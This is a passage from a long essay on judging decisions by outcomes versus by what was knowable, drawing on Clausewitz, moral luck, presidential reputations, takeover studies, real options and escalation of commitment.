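A historian judging a dead general needs some reason other than improving his incentives to count the result. In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz starts by arguing that critics who praise or blame a commander should gather everything he knew, along with his motives, and leave out whatever he could not know, "above all, the result". But he thinks they can never fully do this, because small circumstances are lost from the record and memoirs misrepresent motives. Critics also cannot forget what happened next, and that knowledge affects which earlier events they notice and how they understand them.

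He also does not think that critics should try to see everything as the commander did. A critic with less talent than Napoleon could study the same maps and dispatches and miss what Napoleon saw. That critic may recognise Napoleon's skill only from how events turned out.

Clausewitz still expects critics to reason as far as they can before they turn to the result, and he criticises some of Napoleon's most admired successes. In July 1796 Napoleon gave up his siege of Mantua, losing his siege guns, to march his whole force against the Austrians coming to relieve the town. He won brilliant victories, but Mantua, which would otherwise have fallen very soon, held out for another six months. Clausewitz thinks that 40,000 excellent infantry behind strong siege lines would have had little to fear from 50,000 Austrians. Defending such lines had gone out of fashion, so critics never compared this option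 with what Napoleon did. Clausewitz is equally wary of reasoning backwards from defeat. If an army divides its forces and loses, he expects critics to show that the division caused the loss.

He relies on the result only where nobody can reconstruct the odds, and his example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. The campaign depended on whether capturing Moscow would make Tsar Alexander agree to peace. If Alexander refused, Napoleon would have to retreat, and the campaign would be a strategic defeat however well he had fought it. Napoleon had taken similar gambles before. The Austrian emperor had made peace after Austerlitz in 1805 and Wagram in 1809, and Alexander had done so after Friedland in 1807, but in 1812 Alexander refused.

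Clausewitz concludes that Napoleon judged his opponents correctly in his earlier wars and wrongly when he invaded Russia in 1812, and admits that "in both cases we judge by the result". He rejects the view that the earlier campaigns were reckless and Napoleon's luck finally ran out. He also rejects the view that the invasion deserved to succeed and only a freak event prevented it.

Three successes and a failure are weak evidence for this conclusion. If Napoleon had a 75% chance of peace each time, three peaces in four campaigns was the most likely outcome, and he may have judged the odds correctly in all four. Clausewitz partly concedes this when he says that "right" and "wrong" should mean no more here than our satisfaction when an expectation comes true and our disappointment when it does not. If so, calling Napoleon "wrong" about the failed campaign doesn't show that he judged it badly.

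But earlier in the chapter he gives a better reason for the charge. In 1797 the terror that Napoleon inspired was still fresh, and his enemies had not yet learned what they could achieve by resisting to the last. By 1812, years of enormous wars had weakened that terror, yet Napoleon relied on it when he marched to Moscow. He could have considered this change before he set out. A critic who can show that the odds of peace had fallen far enough can condemn the invasion without relying on Alexander's refusal.

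### Choices that only success could justify

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further than Clausewitz and argued that some choices have no justification until they succeed. He made the argument at a 1976 symposium with Thomas Nagel. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) credits that symposium with prompting the modern debate about "moral luck". Williams imagines a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to devote himself to art. Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent to be a great painter, or whether leaving will help him develop it. Williams concludes that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself" (quoted in *Moral Luck*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

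Only some kinds of failure would show that Gauguin was wrong to go. Williams distinguishes intrinsic luck, which belongs to the project itself, from extrinsic luck, which does not. If Gauguin's ship sinks on the way to Tahiti, nobody finds out whether he could have been a great painter. If he paints there for twenty years and the pictures are mediocre, the project itself has failed. Similarly, in business, an earthquake that destroys a new factory does little to show that building it was a mistake, whereas warehouses full of unsold goods suggest that the founder misjudged the market.

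But a success of the right kind shows only that Gauguin had the talent all along. He is like Jill, the doctor with three drugs, if she had gambled on drug B and it had turned out to be the cure. Leaving turned out best, but that doesn't settle whether he had good reason to expect it would. If other painters had praised his early work, a judge could have roughly estimated his chances before he left, and success would not be the only possible justification. If he had only his confidence to go on, many painters with no talent had equally good grounds for leaving their families.

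Even a Gauguin who chose well for himself may have wronged other people. Rosell, in *Un postimpressionista pels mars del sud*, broadly accepts Williams's conclusions, with corrections, but finds two distinct issues in the example: how moral justification relates to rational justification, and how far morality is vulnerable to luck. Gauguin's wife and children suffered much of the harm from his choice, and great paintings do not make up for it. *Living the life authentic*, an Aeon essay on Williams's example, observes that real people do excuse their selfishness in the name of art. Business leaders can use the same excuse. If a chief executive stakes the staff pension fund on a long shot and wins, the pensioners still ran a risk they had not agreed to.

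Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, applies the problem to politics. He says that the Decembrists, Russian officers who led their troops in a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had established a constitutional government. Because they failed, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Neville Chamberlain betrayed the Czechs, whatever happened next, when he signed the 1938 Munich agreement, which let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. But if Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Munich would not be the great moral disaster people remember Chamberlain for. In such cases, Nagel writes, "how things turn out determines what he has done".

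Judging by results differs from changing one's mind with hindsight, because a judge can say in advance what the verdict will be for each outcome. Someone who starts a violent revolution can know beforehand that success will justify it and that failure will leave him responsible for a great deal of useless suffering. But Nagel also says it seems rational to ignore whatever happened after the choice and judge the decision by the probabilities. On that view, judging by results resembles strict liability, the legal rule that holds people responsible for harm even when they were not at fault. He does not think anyone has resolved the conflict.

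Much of the conflict over judging decisions goes away once the judge separates two questions. The first is how well Chamberlain chose, which depends on what he could have known about Hitler in September 1938. The answer would be the same if Hitler had died of a heart attack that October. The second is how much harm Chamberlain helped to bring about, which depends on what Hitler did later. Nagel accepts that both assessments are possible, and denies only that the first is "the end of the story".

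He also holds that some acts are so bad or so risky that no result can justify them, so a reckless gambler can't defend a bet by pointing out that it succeeded. A judge can apply this limit by writing down, before the result is known, the lowest chance of success that would make the risk acceptable. If a board decides that it would risk the pension fund only with at least a 50% chance of success, a chief executive who risked it on a 5% chance acted wrongly even if the bet succeeded.

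## Waiting for the result, and how early verdicts have fared

A board that has written down the lowest odds it would accept may still wait years to learn how a gamble turned out. Some people think everyone else should also wait before judging the decision. The effects of a large decision can take decades to appear, and governments often keep the papers that explain it secret for nearly as long. Even if a decision shouldn't be judged by its results, the papers are worth waiting for because they record what the decider knew.

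The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that even an observer who knew everything that had happened up to today would have to wait to learn how future historians will see today's events, because their view will depend on things that have not happened yet. Nobody who watched the crowd storm the Bastille in 1789 could have foreseen how the French Revolution would change ideas about who has the right to rule.

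American diplomatic records partly support Danto's argument. State Department historians later picked 1,723 of the department's almost two million cables from 1973 to 1979 for the official history of those years. Cables that diplomats had marked for the most urgent and senior attention were only about four percentage points more likely to be selected than the lowest-rated ones. But Danto's argument is about how important an event will turn out to be, which doesn't settle whether a decision was wise.

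### Presidents' reputations

Harry Truman is the usual example of a reputation that recovered. Gallup's *Presidential Approval Ratings* puts his approval at 87% in June 1945, soon after he became president, and at 22% in February 1952, during the Korean War. He left office in January 1953 with 32% approval. The television network C-SPAN (2021) surveyed 142 historians and other observers of the presidency, who ranked him sixth of 44 presidents.

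Most of the recovery in his reputation took less than ten years and came well before the end of the Cold War. In a 1962 poll, 75 historians ranked him joint eighth of 31. Part of the recovery may not be real, since the low figures come from the public and the high ones from historians, who may have thought well of him all along.

Dwight Eisenhower's case is a clearer reversal, because both rankings came from historians. In 1962, a year after he left office, historians ranked him joint 21st, but those later surveyed by C-SPAN ranked him fifth. The public, 59% of whom approved of him when he left, had been closer to the later view than the 1962 historians were.

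Famous reversals don't show how often early verdicts turn out wrong. Gallup's *Last Trump Job Approval 34%; Average Is Record-Low 41%* describes a president's final rating as often the best guide to how historians will regard him, and the record roughly supports this. Of the 13 presidents from Truman through Donald Trump's first term, six finished with approval above 55%, and C-SPAN's historians placed all six in the top half of their list. Five finished with 34% or less, and of those only Truman is in the top half. The rank correlation between final approval and the historians' order is about 0.5, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Without Truman it is about 0.77. Removing the worst miss would make any forecast look better, but the size of the increase shows how unusual he is.

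Waiting longer does not settle reputations either. Ulysses Grant left office in 1877. Historians ranked him 28th of 29 in 1948, 33rd of 41 in C-SPAN's first survey in 2000, and 20th of 44 in 2021. Few new effects of his presidency can have appeared between 2000 and 2021, so he probably rose because historians had come to care more about his efforts to protect freed slaves. Franklin Roosevelt overtook even George Washington for second place in a survey described by the University of Houston (2024), which drew nearly 200 responses from scholars.

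Thirteen presidents are a small sample, and each rating covers hundreds of decisions. Company takeovers are a better test because there are tens of thousands of them, investors give an early verdict on each one, and the results usually show within a few years.

### The share price as an early verdict

The early verdict on a takeover is the announcement return, the change in the buyer's share price in the days around the news minus the change expected from the shares' usual relation to the market. If the shares rise 3% when the expected rise was 1%, the announcement return is 2%. Finance researchers commonly read this figure as investors' estimate of how much the deal will add to the buyer's value.

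Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) checked that reading against what happened later in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2026 with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author. The study covers 47,543 acquisitions that listed American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. Its main test uses the three-day announcement return, from the day before the news to the day after.

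They measured later success in several ways. When a company pays more for a target than the target's identifiable assets are worth, it records the difference as goodwill, which it must write down if the target loses value. The researchers checked company accounts by hand to see whether the buyer had made a substantial write-down within five years, covering 6,128 of the relatively large deals since 2003. About 15% had, and the average write-down was 57% of the purchase price. For a much larger group of deals, they compared the buyer's profits, as a share of its assets, with its own earlier record and with its industry, both for the first three years after the deal and for years four to six. They also noted whether the company completed the deal or withdrew.

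The correlations between announcement returns and write-downs or profits were all within 0.01 of zero. The measures of success were correlated with one another, at between 0.13 and 0.67, so they were evidently measuring something real. Ben-David and colleagues then tried 22,298 combinations of features, such as the buyer's size, its debts and the form of payment, to find any type of deal in which investors' reactions were informative. A better reaction reliably went with fewer write-downs in both halves of the period for only 59 of these combinations.

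The reactions helped only slightly to predict whether companies completed their deals. When the announcement return was one percentage point lower, the chance of withdrawal was about 0.05 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 5.6%. Even a stronger link would not prove much, because a board may drop a sound deal simply because the share price fell, and regulators, courts and the target's shareholders stop some deals that the buyer still wants.

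Write-downs are an imperfect measure of failure. Managers have some say over when to make one and how large it is, although the study counts only big losses, which are hard to hide for long. A company that buys a rival for its technology and closes the rest of the business may write the purchase down even though it got what it wanted. A recession can also force a write-down on a company that chose well. Profits are imperfect too, because they reflect everything else the buyer does. These faults would weaken the correlation for any early verdict, even a good one, so a low correlation is hard to interpret without another forecast to compare it with.

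### What investors were reacting to

In 2020 Microsoft bought CyberX, a security company, for $0.16bn. Microsoft's announcement return was 2.25%, or $33.5bn for a company then worth about $1,500bn. If that return reflected investors' judgment of the deal, they believed CyberX was worth roughly 200 times its price. If CyberX had been worth twice what Microsoft paid, the shares should have risen by only about 0.01%. Two years later Microsoft announced that it would buy the games company Activision Blizzard for $68bn, more than 400 times as much, and the announcement return was nearly the same, at 2.42%.

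Ben-David and colleagues' explanation is that investors are mostly revising their opinion of the buyer. A company may make an acquisition because its own research has failed or because a new chief executive has changed its strategy, and investors learn this from the announcement. When the buyer is far larger than the target, even a small change in their opinion of the buyer outweighs anything they think about the deal.

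The researchers examined 140 acquisitions by Cisco, which makes networking equipment. In 128 of them (91%), the gain or loss implied by the share price was larger than the cost of the deal, compared with about 27% of deals in the full sample. The dollar size of the share price reaction depended six to thirteen times as much on the buyer's size as on the deal's.

Cancelled deals provide another check, because shares that fell because investors disliked a deal should recover when the company abandons it. Where the shares had fallen when the deal was announced, they rose on news of the withdrawal only 53% of the time. Withdrawal can also bring bad news, such as trouble raising money, but a rate so close to half suggests that much of the original fall had little to do with the deal.

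In a merger of equals, about half of the stock price reaction to the announcement reflects information about the deal, so investors' views deserve more attention than they do in Microsoft's purchase of CyberX. But even among relatively large deals, announcement returns did not reliably predict write-downs.

### What outsiders could have known on the day

Ben-David and colleagues forecast the results of takeovers from facts that were public on the day they were announced, including the buyer's size and debts, the relative size of the deal, the form of payment and whether the target was a listed company. They fitted the forecast to earlier deals and tested it on later ones. It explained about 3% of the variation in write-downs and 4% of the variation in profits, while announcement returns explained none. The equivalent correlations are modest, roughly 0.16 to 0.2, but they show that an early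 verdict could contain some information about these results.

Investors sometimes reacted well to the kinds of deals that were more likely than average to be followed by a write-down. Their reaction was most favorable, with an average return of 2.8%, when a small company made a relatively large purchase of an unlisted target and did not pay entirely in cash. Only 75% of those deals avoided a write-down, compared with 85% of all deals.

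The researchers also followed the buyers' shares for five years and compared them with the shares of similar companies. The 30% of deals with the best forecasts did better than the 30% with the worst by about 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the kind of success being forecast. With forecasts based on announcement returns, the gap was less than 3 points.

The first of those gaps probably overstates how well the deal features predict results, because the researchers fitted this version of the forecast separately to each year's deals, using results that nobody had at the time. The forecasts fitted to earlier deals and tested on later ones are better evidence of what an outsider could have predicted.

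Investors' early judgments did better in another of the study's comparisons. Among completed deals from 2001 onwards, buyers with the best announcement returns lagged similar companies by an average of 1% over five years, while those with the worst lagged by 15%. The medians were much closer, at 21% and 26% behind, so a minority of very successful companies may account for most of the difference in averages. Announcement returns may therefore help a little in predicting how a large group of buyers will perform, but they are a poor basis for judging any one deal.

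The study discredits the early verdict that most finance researchers have relied on and supports another, which starts from how similar deals have turned out. Someone who judges decisions by what was known at the time would also start with a base rate. Ben-David, summarising the findings for a corporate governance forum, warns boards that a chief executive whose deals investors dislike is not necessarily destroying value. Pay that depends on investors' reactions may reward noise.

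Ben-David and colleagues also estimate that companies would have lost about 5% over five years by completing the deals investors liked and withdrawing from the ones they disliked. They would have gained more than 20% by following the forecast based on the deals' features. But these estimates compare companies that withdrew with companies that went ahead, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. Judging how a takeover affected a particular buyer requires some idea of how that buyer would have done without it.

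### Losing bidders as the counterfactual

In *Winning by Losing*, Malmendier, Moretti and Peters (2018) estimated how companies that made a takeover would have done without it by looking at rivals that had bid for the same target and lost. They studied 112 American takeovers since 1985 in which at least two listed companies had made competing bids. They focused on the longer half of these contests, which lasted about a year on average, because a long fight suggests that either side could have won.

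The comparison looks fair because, in the three years before the bidding, the shares of the eventual winners and losers moved closely together and analysts' forecasts of their earnings followed similar paths. In the three years after the takeover, the losers outperformed the winners by 24%. The gap was 35% in contests that newspapers had also reported as contests, and 14% in an international sample.

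Neither investors' first reactions nor an ordinary long-run review would have revealed this. The winners' announcement returns were slightly negative on average but indistinguishable from zero, and they did not predict which winners would fall furthest behind. Over the three years, the winners' shares did about as well as expected against the usual market benchmarks. Someone who waited for the results but looked only at the winners would have concluded that the takeovers did no harm, because they would not have seen that the losers' shares had risen and that the winners had missed out on a similar gain.

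Contested takeovers are unusual, so the 24% does not apply to takeovers in general. The winning bidders in the sample paid an average of 63% more than the target's market value, compared with 48% in a large sample of more ordinary bids, and may have overpaid. Some individual winners may also have chosen well despite the average.

The losers' shares show how the winners might have done if a rival had bought the target, but not how they would have done if nobody had. If a takeover reduces competition and lets the whole industry raise its prices, the losing bidder benefits too. Malmendier and colleagues doubt that losing was more profitable, since the companies in their sample fought long battles to win. But a board that overestimates the value of winning will fight just as hard, so this argument is weaker than it looks. Still, when there are only two bidders, the right comparison for judging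 a board is probably what would have happened if its rival had won.

### Deciding before the results are in

A board usually has to approve or reject the next takeover before it knows how the last one turned out. Suppose a company spends $10bn on an acquisition every year and the results take five years to appear. By the time the board learns how the first deal went, it will have approved four more. If the record of similar deals suggests a 70% chance that each one loses $0.5bn and a 30% chance that it gains $0.5bn, the expected value of each is:

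0.3 × $0.5bn − 0.7 × $0.5bn = −$0.2bn

Waiting for proof would cost the company $0.8bn on average over the four deals. The board should stop buying now unless it expects to learn something worth more than that by continuing.

Voters at an election also cannot leave the office empty until the archives open, and whatever they do will help either to keep the government or to replace it. A board that refuses to judge its chief executive and renews the contract has approved of them in practice. But a board that follows Holmström's advice to delay pay until useful results arrive can decide now who should run the company and settle the bonus later.

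"Too early to tell" can also protect powerful people from criticism they deserve. A minister can promise that a reform will show its benefits in fifteen years, when someone else will hold the post, and dismiss every earlier sign of trouble as too soon to count. If the minister also quotes encouraging figures from the first six months, the appeal for patience is insincere. Outsiders should treat early evidence the same way whether or not it favors the reform.

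### Why a judge cannot expect to be proved wrong in a known direction

People who want to wait often say that the verdict is bound to change. It may well change, but a rational judge cannot expect it to move one way on average. Take the outsider who gave even odds that a chief executive was an expert at choosing long shots, and who would raise that probability to 80% after a success and lower it to 45.7% after a failure. Before the result, the chance of success is 12.5%, so the average of the two later verdicts is:

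0.125 × 80% + 0.875 × 45.7% = 50%

This average equals the outsider's original estimate. The project will probably fail, which would slightly lower the outsider's opinion of the chief executive. Success is unlikely but would raise that opinion by much more, so the two possible changes balance out. If the average had come to 60%, the outsider would already have had reason to say 60%.

The same arithmetic applies to leaders who say that history will vindicate them. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 40% chance that a minister's reform was sound. The journalist also accepts that there is a 70% chance that the results will raise this figure to 80%, and that otherwise they will lower it to 30%. These opinions are inconsistent, because the average of the later verdicts is:

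0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

The journalist should either move to 65% today or give vindication a lower chance, because 40% is consistent only with a one-in-five chance. Either way, the prospect of later evidence is no reason to avoid stating a figure now.

If outsiders can predict which way a set of early verdicts will move, the people who gave them were neglecting something. Investors seem to have neglected public facts about takeovers, to the extent that those facts predicted how the buyers' shares later performed. Presidential approval has also moved predictably. Gallup reports that, before Trump, presidents gained an average of seven points between the election of their successor and the day they left office. George H. W. Bush rose from 34% just before he lost the 1992 election to 56% when he left. This pattern may not show that people had neglected anything, because approval is not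 a probability and people may feel kinder towards a president who is leaving.

The arithmetic also assumes that the judge's values stay the same, so it does not rule out a steady rise like Grant's if historians were changing their minds about what a president should care about.

### Giving a provisional verdict

Someone who has to judge early can give a provisional verdict, which states how confident the judge is, the horizon, and what evidence would change the judge's mind. On the day that a company wins a contested takeover, for example, an analyst might write that there is a 65% chance that its shareholders will be worse off in five years than if the rival had won. The analyst could add that this will fall to 50% if the target keeps nine-tenths of its customers through the first year, and rise to 75% if it does not. If the chance of keeping them is 40%, the figures are consistent:

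0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 75% = 65%

Stating the confidence prevents the analyst from later remembering a mild doubt as a firm prediction. The analyst should also state the horizon, because a verdict can depend on the date, as it has with Sweden's response to the pandemic. Without a stated horizon, either the analyst or the company could wait for a year that supported their view and claim to have been right. Naming in advance the evidence that will count makes it harder for either of them to explain away the loss of customers when it comes.

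The 65% is a forecast of the outcome. The analyst should judge the board's choice separately, and that verdict would change if, for example, a court case revealed that the directors had ignored a reliable forecast of heavy losses.

When a minister says it is too early to judge a reform, journalists can ask what result would count against it, and by what date. The minister might answer that hospital waiting times should be a tenth shorter within four years, and that anything less would be a failure. If the minister cannot name any such result or date, voters have no reason to postpone their judgment.

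## Judging a decision by the later choices it opens

A minister who says in advance what result would count as failure can also plan to stop if it occurs. Being able to stop has value in itself, and people who judge a decision by the later choices it opens would take that value into account.

### A pilot that usually fails

Suppose a company can spend $1bn on a pilot, which will show for certain whether the market for a new service is worth $20bn (a 30% chance) or $4bn (a 70% chance). Entering the market would cost another $10bn. Ignoring interest, the company's two plans are worth:

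- commit to both steps now: 0.3 × $20bn + 0.7 × $4bn − $11bn = −$2.2bn
- run the pilot, then enter only if the market is worth $20bn: 0.3 × ($20bn − $10bn) − $1bn = +$2bn

The plans differ only after bad news. A company that has committed then spends $10bn to get $4bn, while a company that is free to stop loses only the $1bn it spent on the pilot. The news is bad seven times in ten, so the better plan usually ends in a write-off.

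The freedom to stop is worth nothing to a chief executive who will not use it. Someone who always presses on is back at −$2.2bn, whatever the plan said about stopping. If there is a chance p that the chief executive will press on after bad news, the pilot is worth:

$2bn − p × 0.7 × $6bn

This falls to zero when p is about 48%, so the same pilot can be a good decision under one chief executive and a bad one under another, even if both have the same view of the market.

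Uncertainty about the market makes the pilot more valuable, because the company would gain more from good news and could still stay out after bad news. On average the market is worth $8.8bn, less than the $10bn it costs to enter. If everyone knew the market was worth exactly $8.8bn, the pilot would waste $1bn. If the market had a 30% chance of being worth $27bn and was otherwise worth $1bn, the average would still be $8.8bn, but the pilot would be worth 0.3 × $17bn − $1bn, or $4.1bn.

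### Real options and the value of waiting

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share at a fixed price. Myers (1977), in *Determinants of corporate borrowing*, used the term "real options" for a company's opportunities to invest further in its business. In a 1976 working paper with the same title, Myers divided a company's value into its existing assets and its options to make later investments. He also considered a company that sets money aside and promises to invest it whatever happens. This promise would lower the company's value, because it would have to go ahead even with projects that had turned bad. Committing to both steps in the pilot example is a promise of this kind.

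A company that has not yet invested also holds an option, which it gives up by investing. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. The factory will make one widget a year forever at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move for good to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. With future money discounted at 10% a year, the choices are worth:

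- build now: a gain of $800 if the price rises or a loss of $200 if it falls, for an average of +$300
- wait a year and build only if the price has risen: a gain of $773 or nothing, for an average of +$386

The firm should wait, even though building now has a positive expected value. By waiting, it gives up a year's sales but avoids the risk of owning a factory worth less than it cost. This risk matters because the firm cannot undo the investment. A steel plant is useful only for making steel, so when demand for steel falls, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. If the firm could always sell the factory for $800, it would have no reason to wait.

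Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) was the first book to describe this approach in detail. They stressed that waiting brings better but never complete information. If a firm builds the widget factory at once and the price then rises, the firm will look bold and well informed, but building at once was worth $86 less on average than waiting.

Delay can also be a mistake. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm in Pindyck's example should build immediately, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the protection against a fall in price. Waiting may be impossible when a rival is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a patent is about to expire.

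How the missing information will arrive also matters. In work on projects with uncertain costs, Pindyck separates the price of labour and materials, which changes even if the firm builds nothing, from the time and effort the job will take, which the firm learns only by starting. His example is the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s. By the same reasoning, a minister who postpones a reform "until we know more" has a good case if a neighbouring country is already trying it, but a poor one if nobody will learn anything until somebody runs a pilot.

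Some companies seem to take the value of waiting into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* examined when Canadian copper mines added capacity, and by how much. These decisions fitted option theory well, and the test rejected the simpler rule of investing whenever expected income exceeds the cost.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

In a 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, Jeff Bezos compared irreversible decisions to one-way doors and reversible ones to two-way doors. He wanted people to make irreversible decisions slowly, after wide consultation, and to leave reversible ones to individuals or small groups who could act fast. In the following year's letter, he suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have.

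By this standard, a board that spends six months on a price change it could undo in a day has decided badly even if it picks the right price. Bezos thought large companies mostly make this error and so become slow and afraid of risk. In a footnote he conceded that the opposite error may seem rarer partly because of survivorship bias, since companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions "go extinct before they get large".

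A decision can also destroy options. In January 1969 British Rail closed the Waverley Route, a loss-making railway from Edinburgh to Carlisle through the Scottish Borders. Stopping the trains was reversible, but British Rail then lifted the track, and over the following decades people built houses and roads on parts of the route. Scotland reopened about 30 miles of the line in 2015, at a cost of roughly £300m.

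The reopening does not prove that clearing the route was a mistake, since few people in 1969 could have forecast demand in 2015. A fair judgment depends on what it would have cost to keep the choice open. Suppose protecting the empty route from building would have cost £20m, and would have saved £100m if anyone ever wanted the railway back. Protecting it was then worthwhile if the chance of someone wanting it back was above 20%. Someone could have made this estimate in 1969, and approved of stopping the trains while objecting to the loss of the route.

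Debt can destroy options less visibly. In Myers's model, a company with heavy debts may turn down a good investment because its creditors would get most of the benefit. Suppose the company that ran the $1bn pilot has no other assets and owes $12bn, due after it would enter the market. The pilot succeeds, and spending $10bn to enter would create a business worth $20bn. But the shareholders would have to put in the $10bn and would keep only $8bn after paying the creditors, so they refuse. Unless the creditors agree to take less, the debt makes the pilot worthless.

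Keeping options open also has disadvantages for other people. Pindyck points out that uncertainty leads firms to postpone investment, so a government that wants them to invest may achieve more by being stable and credible than by cutting taxes. In 2012, an Australian power company had good reason to delay building a cleaner plant because the opposition was promising to repeal the carbon price. A government that can reverse any policy at any time has many options, but perhaps nobody will build anything that depends on its promises.

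### Options claimed after a failure

A failed venture is not necessarily a mistake if most good pilot projects fail. McGrath's *Falling Forward* (1999) makes this argument about new businesses and criticises an "anti-failure bias" in theories of entrepreneurship. McGrath recommends pursuing ventures whose results could vary widely, but investing only if conditions turn out to be favourable. An entrepreneur who does this will fail often but lose little money each time, so someone who counts only the failures will underrate the approach.

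A leader can claim that almost any loss opened up later choices. They can say that a failed product "taught us about the market", or that an overpriced acquisition "gave us a foothold". If the project had succeeded, they would probably have taken credit for the original plan, so they can defend the decision whatever the result.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, explain why the comparison with financial options often fails. Investors who hold an option on a share can see its price in the market, cannot improve the company themselves, and must decide by a fixed date. A manager developing a new technology usually has no market price and no deadline, and can always try something else. Engineers who miss a target have shown only that they could not meet it with the time and money they had. When customers in one market reject a product, those in another may still want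 it. Adner and Levinthal call this problem the "impossibility of proving failure".

Adner and Levinthal argue that spending money in stages creates an option only if the company is able to abandon the project. A valuation that assumes the company will stop is misleading if it will not. An executive with twenty projects can easily give one up, but a manager whose career depends on that project will look for reasons to continue. At one high-technology firm, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally marked for closure but kept reprieving.

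Their remedy is to limit a project's aims, markets and deadlines before it starts. They admit that a company following strict limits may throw away a discovery it was not looking for.

McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, argue that holding a company to the stopping rules it wrote at the start gives up too much. The company learns as it goes, so those rules may rest on assumptions it now knows to be false. It can also change a project's size or direction without abandoning it. They describe a team that planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, because it assumed that millions of devices would use it within three years. After advice from McGrath, the team started with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it already was. The company later closed the separate venture and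 moved the project into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

Amazon's history supports the point about unplanned discoveries. Amazon reports in a later shareholder letter that its cloud-computing business did not originally plan to offer a database service. Its first attempt at one failed to attract customers, but later versions became central to millions of applications.

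A company should use such discoveries, but a benefit that nobody had thought of could not have been a reason for the original decision. A judge can still give the decision some credit if similar projects have produced unexpected benefits at a known rate. If one abandoned pilot in twenty leads to something worth $4bn, for example, that adds $0.2bn to the average value of abandoning one. This would be too little to justify the plan that was worth −$2.2bn.

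Bezos's account of Amazon Marketplace, the service that lets other sellers use Amazon's site, is harder to assess. He wrote that Amazon "took two big swings and missed", with Auctions and zShops, before it launched Marketplace. According to Amazon, independent sellers' share of the goods sold on its site rose from 3% in 1999 to 58% in 2018. All three services had the same purpose, so it is plausible that the failures were useful steps. But Bezos was writing more than 15 years later, when he knew that Marketplace had worked. A memo from 1999 setting out what Amazon would try next if Auctions failed would be better evidence.

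### Whether people stop

The best-known evidence that people find it hard to stop comes from a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. In it, 240 business students played an executive who had to put $10m of research money into one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how the divisions had performed over the next five years, and divided another $20m between the two divisions. Other students made only the second decision, after reading that a previous executive had made the first.

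Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned that it had done badly gave it about $13m of the new money, while those who had inherited the same bad choice gave it a little over $9m. A struggling division's need for research money would have been the same in both groups, so Staw concluded that people put more into a failing project when they feel responsible for it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

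Later attempts to repeat the experiment have given weaker results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, lists a mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was published before data collection, found partial support for Staw.

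Outsiders should therefore not assume that everyone who starts a project will be unable to end it. Personal responsibility is also only one possible reason to continue, since observers may reward persistence. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found in *Staying the Course* that people place more trust in decision-makers who escalate their commitment, and that those decision-makers are more trustworthy. That trust may be a reasonable judgment of character, but it gives leaders who care about their reputation a reason to continue after a bad pilot. Voters who call every cancelled project a humiliation make it harder for ministers to stop.

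### What an outsider can check early

When a leader defends a risky first step as an option on a later choice, an outsider can test the claim before the results are in. The easiest check is whether the leader named that choice at the start. For example, the leader might have written in a board paper that the company would use a pilot to decide whether to enter a particular market, and what it expected to learn. An explanation that appears only later, such as the suggestion that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter was an option on AI, needs some support from documents of the time.

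The first stake should also be small compared with the later one, and small enough that the decider could bear to lose it, which depends partly on how rich the decider is. Money is only part of the stake. A minister may spend little on testing a new benefit in one town, but announce it as the first stage of a national scheme, sign ten-year contracts with suppliers and close the office that ran the old benefit. Stopping would then be almost as hard as if the scheme had started everywhere.

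A useful stopping rule states what result will end the project, by what date, and who will decide. "We will review progress regularly" specifies none of these. McGrath and colleagues argue that the rule may have to change as people learn more. If it does, the decider should explain the change before seeing the next result, and should not simply postpone the deadline whenever it arrives. It probably helps if someone other than the project's founder decides. Dunegan tested this advice in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. McGrath and colleagues also recommend making costs visible and publicly stating a spending limit, which gives outsiders something to check.

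The decider's past behaviour shows whether the rule is likely to matter. Adner and Levinthal expect companies that really manage projects as options to abandon more of them, and to do so earlier, than other companies. If a chief executive has run ten pilots that brought bad news and pressed on after seven of them, an outsider might put the chance of pressing on again at 70%. The $1bn pilot would then be worth:

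$2bn − 0.7 × 0.7 × $6bn = −$0.94bn

If the chief executive had pressed on after only two of the ten, it would be worth +$1.16bn.

Ten cases is a small sample, and people may change after a bad experience. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier failure affected how far managers later escalated, and that the effect depended on whether they had persisted too long or given up too soon. An outsider should therefore look at the projects a leader continued after good news as well as those the leader stopped after bad news, because a chief executive who abandons every pilot would follow every stopping rule and still lose $1bn each time.

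## How wealth and power change what a decision means

A company worth $500bn can lose $1bn on a failed pilot every year without much harm, but one worth $1.5bn would not survive two such failures. People who judge a decision by what the decider could afford to lose think the two companies should be judged differently, even when both face the same odds and the same possible gain.

### A lottery ticket and a ship's cargo

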